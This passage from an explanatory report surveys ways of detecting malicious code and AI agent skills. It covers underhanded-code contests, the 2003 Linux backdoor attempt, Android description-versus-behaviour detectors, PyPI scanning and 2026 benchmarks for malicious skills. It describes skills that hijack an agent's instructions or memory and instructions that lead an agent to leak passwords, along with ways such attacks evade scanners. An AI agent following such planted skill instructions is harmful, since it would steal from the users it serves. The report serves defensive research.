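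Wheeler also came across unplanned evidence that these flaws are hard to find. The organisers had published a short explanation of each trick, and he found four of them wrong, misleading or unsupported by the published code. For one program, they blamed a miscount on a pair of look-alike characters. The characters were there, but a faulty calculation elsewhere caused the miscount. The organisers made this mistake even though they knew the program was malicious and had a motive to understand it. Wheeler found the flaws easier to spot as he went on, though he had started with the hardest ones, and he suggested that reviewers could train on such examples.

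### The same result in another language

Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. Nick Johnson organised the first Underhanded Solidity Contest in 2017, and the language's developers revived it in 2020 and 2022. They wanted to find weaknesses in the language and in people's programming habits. According to Wheeler, they had already used the 2017 entries to add warnings to their tools. The rules in Solidity (2022) advised entrants to keep their code plausible, since a sudden switch to low-level instructions for no clear reason would look suspicious however clever the flaw was.

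Entrants in the 2022 contest had to write an exchange for digital tokens that looked fair but that someone could manipulate. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) describes Tynan Richards's winning entry, which promised users seven days' notice of any fee increase so that they could withdraw their money first. But the administrator could impose a new fee immediately, with no upper limit, and take everything. The flaw depended on the order in which Solidity carries out the parts of one kind of statement, which is documented but which programmers seldom think about.

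None of the judges found the trick until they read the author's explanation. They were specialists and knew that the program contained a deliberate flaw, which gave them a considerable advantage over someone reviewing an ordinary submission. They did find several other weaknesses, any of which could have convinced a reviewer that they had been thorough. Heintel adds that a good test, or a tool that runs the program on large numbers of varied inputs, would definitely have found the trick.

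### The attempt on Linux in 2003

One well-known attempt of this kind took place outside any contest. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the case. In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the source code for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added two lines that looked like a routine check to reject an invalid request. Because one character was missing, the lines set a value instead of comparing it, and any program that made the invalid request in the right way would gain complete control of the machine.

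Larry McVoy, whose company made the system that stored the master copy, caught the change because it lacked the pointer to an approval record that every approved change carried. It was also missing from the master copy. McVoy (2003) admitted on the kernel developers' mailing list that he hadn't noticed the flaw in the code until another reader pointed it out.

The missing character alone would have proved nothing, because C programmers often make the same slip. Evidence from outside the code made the case much stronger. The author had broken in to bypass the approval process, and the log credited the change to a kernel developer who had not made it, as Linux Today's *KernelTrap* reported. The reader who explained the flaw to McVoy also noticed that the error the added lines were supposed to report would have had no effect because of the next line, so an honest author would have had little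 reason to write them. We can be confident that the act was deliberate even though nobody has identified the person responsible.

If a contributor with a good record had submitted the same two lines through the normal process, reviewers who found the flaw might reasonably have corrected it and thanked the contributor for the rest of the work.

### Why the contests cannot say how often reviewers are fooled

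The contests show that a skilled programmer can write harmful code that experts will accept as a mistake. They did not test whether reviewers can tell malice from error in general.

To test it, researchers would need to mix the underhanded programs with honest mistakes of similar kinds, then have reviewers sort them without knowing which were which. The contest judges knew that every program was malicious, so when they awarded points for deniability, they were predicting how an innocent explanation would sound to someone else. They might have overestimated how convincing it would be. A reviewer with a hundred honest mistakes for comparison could notice, for example, that honest bugs tend to cause trouble at random, whereas a contest bug causes trouble only when it benefits a particular person. In 2013 the judges gave extra credit for flaws that let the attacker into other people's accounts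 without letting those people into the attacker's.

The winning entries can't be used to estimate an error rate either, because the judges chose them for being hard to detect. No judge spotted the trick in the best program of 2022, but this reveals little about how they would do on a typical program. According to the commentary, the trick in the third-place program might be easy to spot, especially for readers expecting one.

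Controlled studies of code review do provide error rates, though for a different task. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants code with a common and easily corrected flaw. Many who missed the flaw at first found it once they were warned about it, but 60 participants still could not.

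These results suggest that reviewers miss many flaws even when nobody has tried to disguise them, and that it matters a great deal whether they are looking for one. But the participants only had to find a flaw, not judge whether its author was honest. A realistic study of how reviewers judge honesty would be difficult, because they behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Testing them without their knowledge raises ethical problems, as researchers at the University of Minnesota discovered when they sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel's maintainers.

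The contests also don't show how common underhanded code is. Entrants competed on subtlety, which a thief doesn't need if a cruder method works. The ClawHavoc attackers, for example, told users to install malware as a "prerequisite". Most malicious skills may be much cruder than contest entries, in which case reviewers would do better on them than the Solidity judges did. But subtle ones are less likely to be detected and counted, so the crudeness of the known cases is weak evidence about the rest.

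Agent skills raise a further difficulty because these contests were about code, and much of a skill is prose. Some of Wheeler's precautions carry over to SKILL.md. A registry can reject invisible or look-alike characters in English as easily as in C. But no compiler checks whether an instruction is ambiguous, and vague wording is so common in honest documentation that it makes a ready excuse. An instruction to "include all relevant settings" when reporting an error could lead an agent to send out a password, and the author could plausibly claim never to have thought of passwords as settings. Comments in code can also make a reader less careful. Wheeler quotes the organiser of a JavaScript contest, who found it easier to skip over code that had a good comment above it.

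### Rejecting unclear code without judging the author

A reviewer can sometimes reject code without deciding what its author intended. Wheeler left deliberately obfuscated programs out of his study because a reviewer can refuse to trust them just for being hard to understand. Many of his precautions extend this principle to code that looks normal but uses a construction known to mislead people. He quotes researchers who defend MISRA C by arguing that its rules exist to prevent errors, not to find them. Under those rules, a programmer may use a dangerous construction only if it is necessary and safe, and if the programmer can quickly convince a colleague of both.

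A reviewer can reject the 2009 luggage program just by showing that it breaks a rule. Calling it malicious would require showing that the author left out a punctuation mark on purpose, which is nearly impossible from the code alone. An honest author can correct the program in a few minutes without being accused of anything, while a dishonest one must remove the flaw or hide it elsewhere, and the rules leave fewer places to do so.

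The rules have to be specific, because the winning programs were short and clear, and readability alone would not be enough to stop them. Åkesson's program, for example, redefined a name from C's standard mathematics library. Wheeler's list of precautions includes a ban on reusing common library names, and such a rule would probably have stopped the program however innocent it looked.

Strict rules also produce false alarms, and volunteers who share a skill for free may give up if a registry keeps sending it back. Some legitimate code is hard to simplify. Wheeler found that many winners of a similar contest for cryptography had exploited highly technical weaknesses that he thought only specialists could be expected to find, so clearer code would have been little help to anyone else.

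A rule that no skill may print a key would suit the case of the careless weather skill. A registry could send the skill back with the offending line marked, and do the same with a thief's identical skill. Either way, future users would be safe from that leak. The registry would still have to decide whether to warn people who had already installed the skill that someone might have taken their keys, and whether to let the author keep publishing.

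## Comparing what software does with what it says it does

A rule against printing keys applies equally to honest and hostile authors. Researchers who wanted software to tell the two apart have mostly treated a sensitive action as suspect if neither the program's stated purpose nor anything the user did accounts for it. They developed this approach mainly on Android apps between 2013 and 2015. Android made the comparison easy to automate because every app in the Google Play store had a written description and had to request permission to read the address book, record sound and so on.

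### Looking for a reason in the description

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that searches an app's description for the reason behind each permission. A keyword search does this badly because it matches "contact me", which has nothing to do with the phone's contacts, and misses an offer to share an exercise with friends by email, which implies access to contacts without using the word.

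WHYPER therefore analyses the grammar of each sentence in the description, reducing it to actions and the things they apply to. It then compares the result with a list of resources, such as contacts, and the actions that go with them, which the researchers derived from Android's developer documentation. A sentence that matches counts as a reason for the permission. If none matches, an app store could warn the user or ask the developer to explain.

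The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 popular apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. They read all 9,953 sentences in the apps' descriptions and judged that 763 explained a permission. WHYPER marked 751 sentences, 622 of them correctly, for a precision of 82.8% and a sensitivity of 81.5%. A keyword search had about the same sensitivity, but its precision was about 42 percentage points lower. WHYPER missed some sentences that required common sense to understand. For example, one app invited users to blow into the microphone to put out a candle, and WHYPER did not connect this with recording sound.

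These figures measure how well WHYPER finds explanations. Pandita and colleagues did not test whether it finds malware. They expected it to do poorly on internet access, because nearly all apps routinely use the internet. That would be a serious gap for the weather skill, because its web request is what a reviewer most needs explained.

### Comparing an app with others of its kind

Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, did not look for an explanation in any single description. Their system, CHABADA, learned what was normal for each kind of app and looked for exceptions. It worked in five steps:

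1. The researchers collected 22,521 free apps from Google Play.
2. A statistical model found 30 topics in the descriptions. A topic is a set of words that tend to occur together, such as "weather", "forecast" and "temperature".
3. CHABADA sorted the apps into 32 clusters with similar mixes of topics.
4. It listed the sensitive calls in each app's code, meaning requests to the operating system that need a permission.
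5. Within each cluster, it modelled the usual set of calls and ranked the apps by how far they departed from it.

Suppose that a weather app and a calculator contain the same call, which asks for the phone's location. The weather app's description puts it in a cluster with other weather apps. If 90 out of 100 of those also ask for the location, the call is normal there and the app gets a low rank. If only 2 out of 100 calculators ask for it, the same call pushes the calculator towards the top of its cluster's list, and a person should take a look. (These numbers are invented. The study had a weather cluster but none for calculators, so a real calculator might have landed among general utilities, where the call could have stood out less.)

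The person might find that the calculator uses the location to look up the local sales tax, as its description explains. The weather app might be selling its users' location data to advertisers. CHABADA would not detect this, because it records only whether a call is present, not what happens to the data.

One of the researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all, and judged 42 (26%) malicious, 20 (13%) dubious and 98 (61%) benign. The dubious apps did something undisclosed but not necessarily against the user's interests. One outlier, a guide to London restaurants, read the phone number, the device's identifier and the list of user accounts, and sent them to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

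In a second test, CHABADA flagged 56% of 172 known malicious apps, without prior examples of malware, and 16% of the benign ones. When the researchers treated all apps as one group instead of clustering them, the system caught only 24% of the malware. *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors* (Gorla, 2015) later reported a detection rate above 70%. On the original figures, CHABADA flagged malicious apps about 3.5 times as often as benign ones. If 2% of apps were malicious, roughly the share that Snyk confirmed among skills, only about 7% of the flagged apps would be malicious.

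### Asking what set off the action

A description covers a whole app, but the same app can send data for both good and bad reasons. In *AppIntent* (2013), Yang, Yang and colleagues proposed judging each transfer by whether the user intended it. They thought a machine probably could not decide this, so they built a tool to help a person decide.

AppIntent first traces the routes by which private data could leave the app. For each route, it works out the sequence of button presses, system events and inputs needed to trigger it. It then runs the app on a phone with those inputs and highlights each button as it goes, so an analyst sees what the user would have seen. In a messaging app, the replay shows someone choosing a message, pressing "forward", typing a name and pressing "send". In another replay, a Snake game sends out the phone's location after 15 minutes, although the player has done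 nothing to request it.

The researchers tried the tool on 750 malicious apps and 1,000 popular free ones. They counted 219 unintended transfers and 17 intended ones in the malicious apps, and 26 unintended and 29 intended in the popular apps. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower total for unintended transfers.) Three Android experts watched 100 of the replays, and all three agreed with the researchers about 98 of them, usually in under a minute. This is good evidence that the replays are easy to interpret, though the experts and the researchers could share a mistaken idea of what users want.

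A transfer the user did not intend is also weak evidence of malice. Of the 26 unintended transfers in popular apps, 24 involved device identifiers, which the researchers believed apps commonly used to recognise returning users. The two replays that divided the experts were of this kind. The tool also found 96 apps that carelessly wrote private data to the phone's log, where other apps might read it, much as the careless weather skill prints its key.

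Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2015) automated the judgement in *AppContext* by looking at the circumstances of each sensitive call. They reasoned that malware has to run often enough to be profitable but not so often that anyone notices, so its triggers should differ from those of legitimate features. One greetings app in their study sent text messages in three situations: when the user pressed "send", when the phone's signal changed during the night, and when the app opened at least 12 hours after it had last connected. In the second and third situations, the messages went to a malicious server.

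AppContext starts from each sensitive call and works backwards through the code to find the event that triggers it, such as a button press or a change in the phone's state. It also lists the conditions that must hold, such as the time of day. A classifier trained on labelled examples then decides whether the call looks malicious, and one malicious call is enough to flag the app.

In a test on 202 malicious and 633 benign apps, AppContext found 192 of the malicious ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the benign ones (4%). When the classifier was given only the call an app made and the permission that call needed, it found 169 malicious apps and raised 78 false alarms. When it was given only the trigger and the conditions, it found 187 and raised 27 false alarms. In this data, knowing when an app acted was more useful than knowing what it did.

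These results probably overstate how accurate AppContext would be in practice. Nearly a quarter of the apps were malicious, which raises precision. AppContext's precision was 88%, but the same error rates would give about 31% at a base rate of 2%. The researchers also split individual calls, rather than whole apps, at random between training and testing, so calls from the same malicious app could appear in both sets. AppContext did worst on calls that followed a user's action and had no other conditions, which is how most legitimate features work.

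### Later versions and other kinds of software

Several later projects address these weaknesses. Saarland University's *App mining* page lists two successors to CHABADA: MUDFLOW, which looks for abnormal uses of sensitive data, and BACKSTAGE, which looks for oddities in an app's user interface. FlowIntent, by Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), addresses the same question as AppIntent without an analyst. It infers from an app's name, description and screens whether the app's function requires a given data transfer.

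Pandey and colleagues trace the comparison beyond phones, through research on browser extensions and voice-assistant add-ons. In 2014 a system called Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions on web pages that adapted to draw out each extension's behaviour. In 2020 SkillExplorer sent natural-language requests to 30,801 voice-assistant add-ons and compared the data each one asked for with its declared policy. On these platforms, developers tended to request more access than they needed. When an agent skill declares its tools, the declaration more often understates what the skill can do, because nothing enforces it.

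For agent skills, language models have largely replaced WHYPER's grammatical analysis and CHABADA's word counts. They can compare a description with the scripts directly, without a fixed list of permissions. Human reviewers make this comparison too. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, two reviewers did not flag a skill for a sensitive capability alone, and they left it unflagged if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate.

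### What the Python Package Index needed

A method that works in a study may still raise too many false alarms for a registry to use. The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download Python libraries, introduced automated malware checks in 2020, and its administrators switched them off within about two years. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022; published in 2023 as *Bad Snakes*), Vu, Newman and Meyers investigated what the administrators needed and whether existing tools could provide it.

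The interviewees were two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic. This is a small sample, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware. An administrator could spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Each week PyPI received around 20,000 new releases and took down about 20 malicious packages, so spending one minute on each malicious package would fill those 20 minutes.

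The administrators therefore wanted almost no false positives. They considered even a rate of 0.01% too high, and Vu and colleagues put the acceptable limit at 0.001% for a tool that scans packages after publication, and lower for one that blocks them. The workload alone would not seem to require such a strict limit, since 0.01% of 20,000 releases a week is only two false alarms. But the administrators also did not want alerts in the middle of the night, and a tool that blocked packages would need an appeals process.

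They were much more relaxed about missed attacks. They assumed a sophisticated attacker could get past any scanner and wanted help only with the steady stream of crude attacks. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict with evidence, so that a person could confirm it quickly before removing anything.

Vu and colleagues tested PyPI's own checks and two other tools on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. They first scanned only the setup file, which runs during installation, and then all the Python files. The table shows the percentage of packages that triggered at least one alert.

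| Tool and files scanned | Malicious | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI checks, setup file | 58.9 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
| PyPI checks, all files | 85.7 | 94.2 | 67.8 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, setup file | 50.6 | 41.7 | 33.1 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, all files | 85.1 | 96.6 | 77.2 |
| Bandit4Mal, setup file | 66.7 | 79.5 | 70.2 |
| Bandit4Mal, all files | 90.5 | 96.6 | 84.6 |

When the tools scanned all files, every tool flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Popular packages contain far more code, and so more code that looks suspicious; one popular package set off 124,267 alerts. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package made the tools miss much of the malware. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 14.9%, would mean about 3,000 false alarms a week at PyPI, or 50 hours of checking at a minute each.

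These tools searched for suspicious patterns without considering what a package was for, so the study does not directly test the comparison of purpose with behaviour. It does offer some support for AppContext's approach. Rules about starting other programs fired about equally often on malicious and benign setup files, but network access during installation was a better sign of malice. Still, AppContext's false-positive rate of 4% is thousands of times higher than the limit Vu and colleagues set for PyPI. By Xiong and Zhang's figures, ClawHub grew by about 2,400 skills a week between March and June 2026, so a scanner with a 4% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 100 honest skills a week.

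PyPI relied instead on outside researchers, many of them at security companies. They ran scanners, sorted through the false alarms and reported what was left, in return for publicity. A scanner that produces too many false alarms for an administrator to use can still be useful to researchers with more time and a commercial reason to look.

### Objections to the comparison

An attacker writes both the description and the code, so can make them agree. Pandita and colleagues concede that WHYPER does not try to detect lies, but argue that a strange admission in a description will put users off, and that a false description gives the store grounds to remove the app and may support a prosecution. This argument holds when the attacker needs something that the advertised purpose cannot explain, but not when the attacker picks a purpose to suit the theft, such as a voice-notes app for eavesdropping.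 CHABADA has the same weakness, since the London restaurant guide would not have stood out if its description had placed it among apps that openly carry advertising.

Honest developers often leave things out of their descriptions. CHABADA's dubious apps included a popular fitness app that could record audio and a major email app that could send text messages, neither with a clear explanation. Poor descriptions also put apps in the wrong group. CHABADA grouped a racing game with language apps because its brief description mentioned the languages it supported. One remedy is to treat a mismatch as a reason to ask for better documentation. Another is to generate the description from the code, as the DescribeMe system does in *Towards Automatic Generation of Security-Centric Descriptions for Android Apps*. A generated description shows users what the app does, but a reviewer can't use it to determine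 whether the developer left something out deliberately.

Unusual functions can also be harmless. CHABADA flagged the music app SoundCloud for recording audio, which few apps in its cluster did, although SoundCloud's users record and share their own music. In the "money" cluster, so many apps collected private data for advertisers that two poker games stood out for not doing so. Gorla and colleagues acknowledge that their system can identify only what is uncommon. They present it as a way to choose which apps people should examine and as a supplement to ordinary malware detectors.

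### Why skills are harder to compare

All four Android systems assume that the description is separate from the program. Rewriting an app's store page doesn't change how the app behaves. But much of an agent skill's program is the text of SKILL.md. A line that tells the agent to back up the user's settings to a certain address discloses the transfer and also causes it. By WHYPER's logic, that line explains the transfer, so an attacker who writes the theft as a plain instruction has, in a sense, fully documented it. Even the short description at the top of the file affects when the agent uses the skill.

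Honest authors have to write down any step they want the agent to carry out, so they are less likely to leave it undocumented. This does not apply to bundled scripts, which can do things that SKILL.md never mentions.

CHABADA and AppContext also depend on a known list of sensitive calls, which Android's permission system supplied. A skill can instruct the agent in ordinary language to do almost anything the user's account allows, and the agent may choose different commands each time. AppIntent could replay a fixed series of button presses, but repeating a request to an agent may not produce the same actions. The trigger is also less informative, because a malicious weather skill can steal a key when the user asks for a forecast, which is also when a legitimate one would use it.

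CHABADA also assumes that most programs in a group are benign, but a single campaign can undermine that assumption in a registry. By Koi's first count, ClawHavoc supplied more than a tenth of ClawHub's skills. Many of the campaign's skills posed as the same few kinds of tool, so malicious behaviour could have looked normal in a small cluster.

A reviewer can still compare the skill with something its author did not write, above all the user's request. A request for tomorrow's weather in Oslo justifies contacting a weather service and sending it the weather key, but not opening a file of other passwords. It doesn't justify printing the key either, so this comparison would flag the careless log as well as the theft.

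## Tests of detectors on labelled skills

Researchers test a detector on a benchmark, a set of skills already labelled malicious or benign, and count the malicious skills it misses and the benign ones it flags. The results depend as much on the labels as on the detector, because labelling skills from real registries requires the same judgements about intent that the detector is supposed to make.

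### Where the labels come from

Researchers can collect skills that attackers have published, but then someone has to judge what the author intended. They can also make malicious skills themselves, usually by adding an attack to an honest skill. They then know the intent for certain, but the attack may not resemble what real attackers do. Labels on benign skills are often less reliable, since in many collections the only evidence that a skill is benign is that no scanner has flagged it.

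Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections, totalling 182,699 records, in *MaliciousSkillBench*. They accepted a skill as malicious only if its text was available and the evidence went beyond a scanner's verdict. Eleven of the collections supplied 8,414 such skills. Of these, 3,966 were accepted because researchers built the attack, and another 4,180 because of human judgement together with a record of the skill running. Only about 13% of the 8,414 came from real attackers, including the 703 that Guo and colleagues gathered for MalSkillBench.

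After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 7,539 malicious skills. They dropped another 34 because at least one collection listed the same text as benign, which left 7,505. They were stricter about benign skills and kept 2,235 of 48,217 candidates, each with some positive evidence of being benign. The finished benchmark has 9,740 skills, 77% of them malicious.

About 73% of the malicious records in the public collection Agent Skill Malware also appear in MalSkillBench, another public collection. If a detector were trained on one and tested on the other, the test would partly measure how well it had memorized its training examples.

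Nine of the collections, with 4,983 malicious skills between them, describe their attacks in enough detail to compare. About 67% of these skills run or deliver hostile code, 34% manipulate the agent's instructions, goals or memory, and 20% abuse its privileges or tools. A skill can belong to several groups. But one collection, SkillTrustBench, supplies 2,755 of the 3,320 skills in the largest group, so the percentages reflect how researchers built their collections more than what attackers do.

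### One benchmark, three ways to split it

A detector that learns from examples has to be tested on skills it has not seen, and the result depends on how unfamiliar they are. Wang and colleagues split the benchmark in three ways:

- In the random split, the detector trains on 70% of the skills, and 20% are for testing. (The other 10% are for adjusting settings.)
- In the structure-disjoint split, malicious skills built on a similar template all go on the same side, so the detector cannot succeed by recognising a template.
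- In the source-disjoint split, three whole collections are kept for testing.

They trained three simple classifiers on the skills' instruction text. The best was a support vector machine (SVM), which here gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for malicious skills and the F1 for honest ones. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1.

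| Split | Word-based SVM | Range for all three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.932 | 0.882–0.932 |
| Structure-disjoint | 0.916 | 0.860–0.916 |
| Source-disjoint | 0.665 | 0.653–0.665 |

The classifiers performed almost as well on new attack templates, but they made many more errors on skills from new collections, and almost all the additional errors were false positives. In the source-disjoint test, the SVM caught 95.6% of the malicious skills (802 of 839) but also flagged 62.4% of the non-malicious ones (340 of 545), compared with 9.4% in the random split.

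The training data may explain this result. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used the same split and lists 1,521 honest skills in its training set, 1,478 of them from SkillTrustBench. A classifier trained on these examples can learn what an honest SkillTrustBench skill looks like and treat any other style as a sign of malice. When Wang and colleagues balanced the training data, the share of honest skills flagged fell to 43.3%, which is still far too high.

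They also ran three existing scanners on the source-disjoint test.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based SVM | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector raised few false alarms, largely because they flagged few skills at all. SkillFortify flagged honest skills about twice as often as malicious ones. These results probably understate how well the scanners work in normal use, because Wang and colleagues gave them only the instruction text and switched off SkillSpector's language model.

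Most of the honest skills in this test, 455 of the 545, come from a collection that Huang and colleagues describe as security tooling. The SVM flagged 293 of them (64%). It also flagged 47 of the other 90 honest skills (52%), which are unrelated to security, so unfamiliar style seems to cause more of these errors than security content does.

### Verifying skills by running them

For MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues had a language model add attacks to copies of legitimate skills and list the signs each attack should leave. They then ran the resulting skills to make the labels more reliable. In each run, they gave a coding agent in an isolated container an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, and recorded the agent's file, process and network activity.

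A skill passed if the record contained one of the listed signs, or if a second language model judged with at least 70% confidence that the attack had taken place. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks written as instructions to the agent, which often leave no trace in the system's records. For the written attacks, the label depends on how the second model interpreted the agent's reply. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as verified even if the agent had noticed it and refused.

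Two researchers then checked 300 of the skills that had passed and agreed with the label every time. They could see the evidence that had produced the label, so this is a weaker test than labelling the skills afresh. Running a skill verifies what it does but not the intent behind it. The researchers knew the intent was malicious because they had ordered the attacks themselves.

They could not know this about the 703 skills from the wild, so two researchers read each skill's code and instructions. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite to hide the attack, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. About a third of the 703 targeted cryptocurrency. Only 12 attacked the agent itself, for instance by changing its goals or which instructions it obeys.

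Because real attacks are so alike, a detector can do well on them by recognising one trick. The malware-checking service VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the wild skills but 21.6% of the whole benchmark. The first figure is a better guide to how many of the attacks published so far VirusTotal would catch, and the second is a better guide to how it would cope if attackers changed their methods.

### Three detectors and their mistakes

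Huang and colleagues built SkillScreen, which classifies a skill using only the text of its SKILL.md. They trained a small language model on labelled skills to score how well each text supports the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious." The system has no separate step for working out what the skill is for. In effect, it measures how closely a skill resembles the malicious examples the model was trained on.

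On the structure-disjoint split, SkillScreen caught 95.6% of malicious skills and flagged 3.3% of honest ones. On the source-disjoint split, it caught 97.3% but flagged 36.0%. Some of the errors came from a collection of short skills written from a single template, in which the honest and malicious versions differ only in their commands. For example, an honest version might display information about the computer, while a malicious one deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 malicious versions and all 90 honest ones.

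GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, read the commands and flagged none of the 90 honest versions. But it caught only 42.8% of malicious skills across the whole split. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better.

SkillScreen also misses more malicious skills when their commands do not appear in SKILL.md. Huang and colleagues rewrote 200 malicious skills so that the commands no longer appeared there, and SkillScreen's sensitivity fell from 96.6% to 67.5%. Rewording the prose while leaving the commands in place made almost no difference.

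Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLite*, took an approach closer to the Android research, comparing what a skill does with what it is for. Their system works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules search every file for sensitive operations, hidden content and attempts to control the agent.
2. A small language model reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities that the stated purpose should need.
3. The system puts each finding together with the surrounding code or text.
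4. The language model decides whether the findings are necessary for the purpose, whether anything in the files explains them innocently, and whether they add up to an attack.

SkillLite caught 86.9% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 5.1% of the honest ones. On a set of 157 malicious skills from real registries and 299 honest ones, it caught only 73.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the honest ones. Ou and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to harmful behaviour that seemed to fit the skill's declared function, which the attacker chooses.

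Comparing a skill with its purpose helped the system mainly by catching more malicious skills. When Ou and colleagues removed that step and tested the system on SkillTrustBench, false alarms fell from 5.0% to 0.2%, but sensitivity also fell, from 96.1% to 29.2%. The small model flagged far more skills, usually correctly, when it had a purpose to compare them against.

Etteib and colleagues started from the idea that a malicious instruction works only if the agent's model attends to it. "Attention" here means the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the model's processing of the rest. A very small model reads the whole skill, and the detector keeps the five passages that receive the most attention. A larger model then judges whether any of them is malicious. Attention only selects the passages, so the evidence of malice is the larger model's judgement of them. Judging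 about 135,000 skills cost an estimated $34.

In the laboratory, Etteib and colleagues set the detector to avoid false alarms. It flagged none of the 120 honest skills and caught 11 of the 21 malicious ones. The larger model caught 10 when it judged every passage, so this test is weak evidence on whether selecting passages by attention helps.

The evidence from real registries is better. Of the 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, the attention-based detector found 109, and the larger model found 81 when it read each skill in full. The difference was greatest among the 82 skills that posed as harmless tools. The detector found 68 of these and the larger model 37, apparently because the model missed the harmful part among pages of ordinary documentation. The 131 exclude any malicious skill that neither method flagged, so these counts don't give either method's true sensitivity.

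Many of the detector's 27 false alarms came from text about security. Some skills warned users about malware, and others contained fake passwords used to test programs that search for leaked secrets. Of the detector's 22 misses, 13 were short installation commands that the software had failed to separate from the surrounding text.

*MalSkills* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth system, which looks for connections between files. SKILL.md might instruct the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file might add the user's cloud password to it, and a script might upload the result. Each step could be innocent, so the system traces whether the password that one file reads is the data that another sends. It scored an F1 of 0.93 on 200 real skills, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Tracing the data shows that a password leaves the machine, but a careless author's diagnostic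 tool could produce the same trace.

### Careless and dual-use skills in the honest class

None of these scores measures how a detector classifies careless skills, such as the weather skill that prints its key. Measuring this would require a test set whose non-malicious skills include labelled examples of careless and dual-use skills that use the same capabilities as the malicious ones.

| Test set | Honest class | Careless skills | Dual-use skills |
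|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousSkillBench | 2,235 skills with positive evidence of being benign | Left out | Left out, though many of the honest skills concern security |
| MalSkillBench | The 4,000 most-downloaded ClawHub skills | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| SkillTrustBench, as Ou and colleagues used it | 1,643 skills labelled normal | Left out | Not labelled |
| Etteib and colleagues' laboratory set | 623 skills that earlier studies had labelled clean | Not labelled | Not labelled |

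Wang and colleagues reasonably left out the 1,451 records in their collections labelled vulnerable and the 139 labelled harmful or dual-use, because it would have been wrong to call them malicious and misleading to call them safe. But the vulnerable records are the hard cases. They include 437 from the credential study by Chen and colleagues and the 1,014 SkillTrustBench skills labelled "suspicious", which Ou and colleagues also dropped from their test.

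The honest skills in MalSkillBench had all passed ClawHub's own security screening, which may have removed the ones most likely to cause false alarms. Some of those left are probably careless. Snyk found that 7.1% of ClawHub skills mishandled credentials, and at that rate about 280 of the benchmark's 4,000 honest skills would too. Flagging one of these counts as a false positive, but the published scores do not separate such errors from others.

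A high score on these test sets therefore does not show that a detector can distinguish malicious skills from careless ones. A detector that classified every leaked key as theft could still score well if few honest skills leaked keys. Only the field review by Etteib and colleagues counted dual-use skills separately. Dual-use skills accounted for 80 of the 359 flags reviewed.

Researchers could build a better test from existing material by putting the vulnerable records back as a third class and reporting how often each detector flags them as malicious.

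### How many alarms would be right

Benchmarks also contain a much higher proportion of malicious skills than registries do. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 0.16% are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed with the help of sandbox runs. Suppose also that a detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, which are illustrative rates and not those of any particular product.

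- There are 160 malicious skills, and the detector catches 60% of them, giving 96 true alarms.
- There are 99,840 honest skills, and the detector flags 5% of them, giving 4,992 false alarms.
- Of the 5,088 alarms, 96 are right, which is 1.9%.

Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. With perfect sensitivity, the detector would give 160 true alarms and the same 4,992 false ones, so 3.1% would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the original sensitivity, the detector could flag only about one non-malicious skill in a thousand.

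The same calculation gives a rough idea of what the measured error rates would mean at a base rate of 0.16%.

| Detector and test | Malicious caught | Honest flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar attack structures | 95.6% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 97.3% | 36.0% | 0.4% |
| SkillLite, MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5, unfamiliar attack structures | 72.1% | 0.7% | 14% |

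The last row is the least certain because GPT-5.5 flagged about three of 447 honest skills, and one or two more would change the result considerably. Huang and colleagues accept that SkillScreen, at its most sensitive setting, should be used to choose skills for people to review, not as an alarm.

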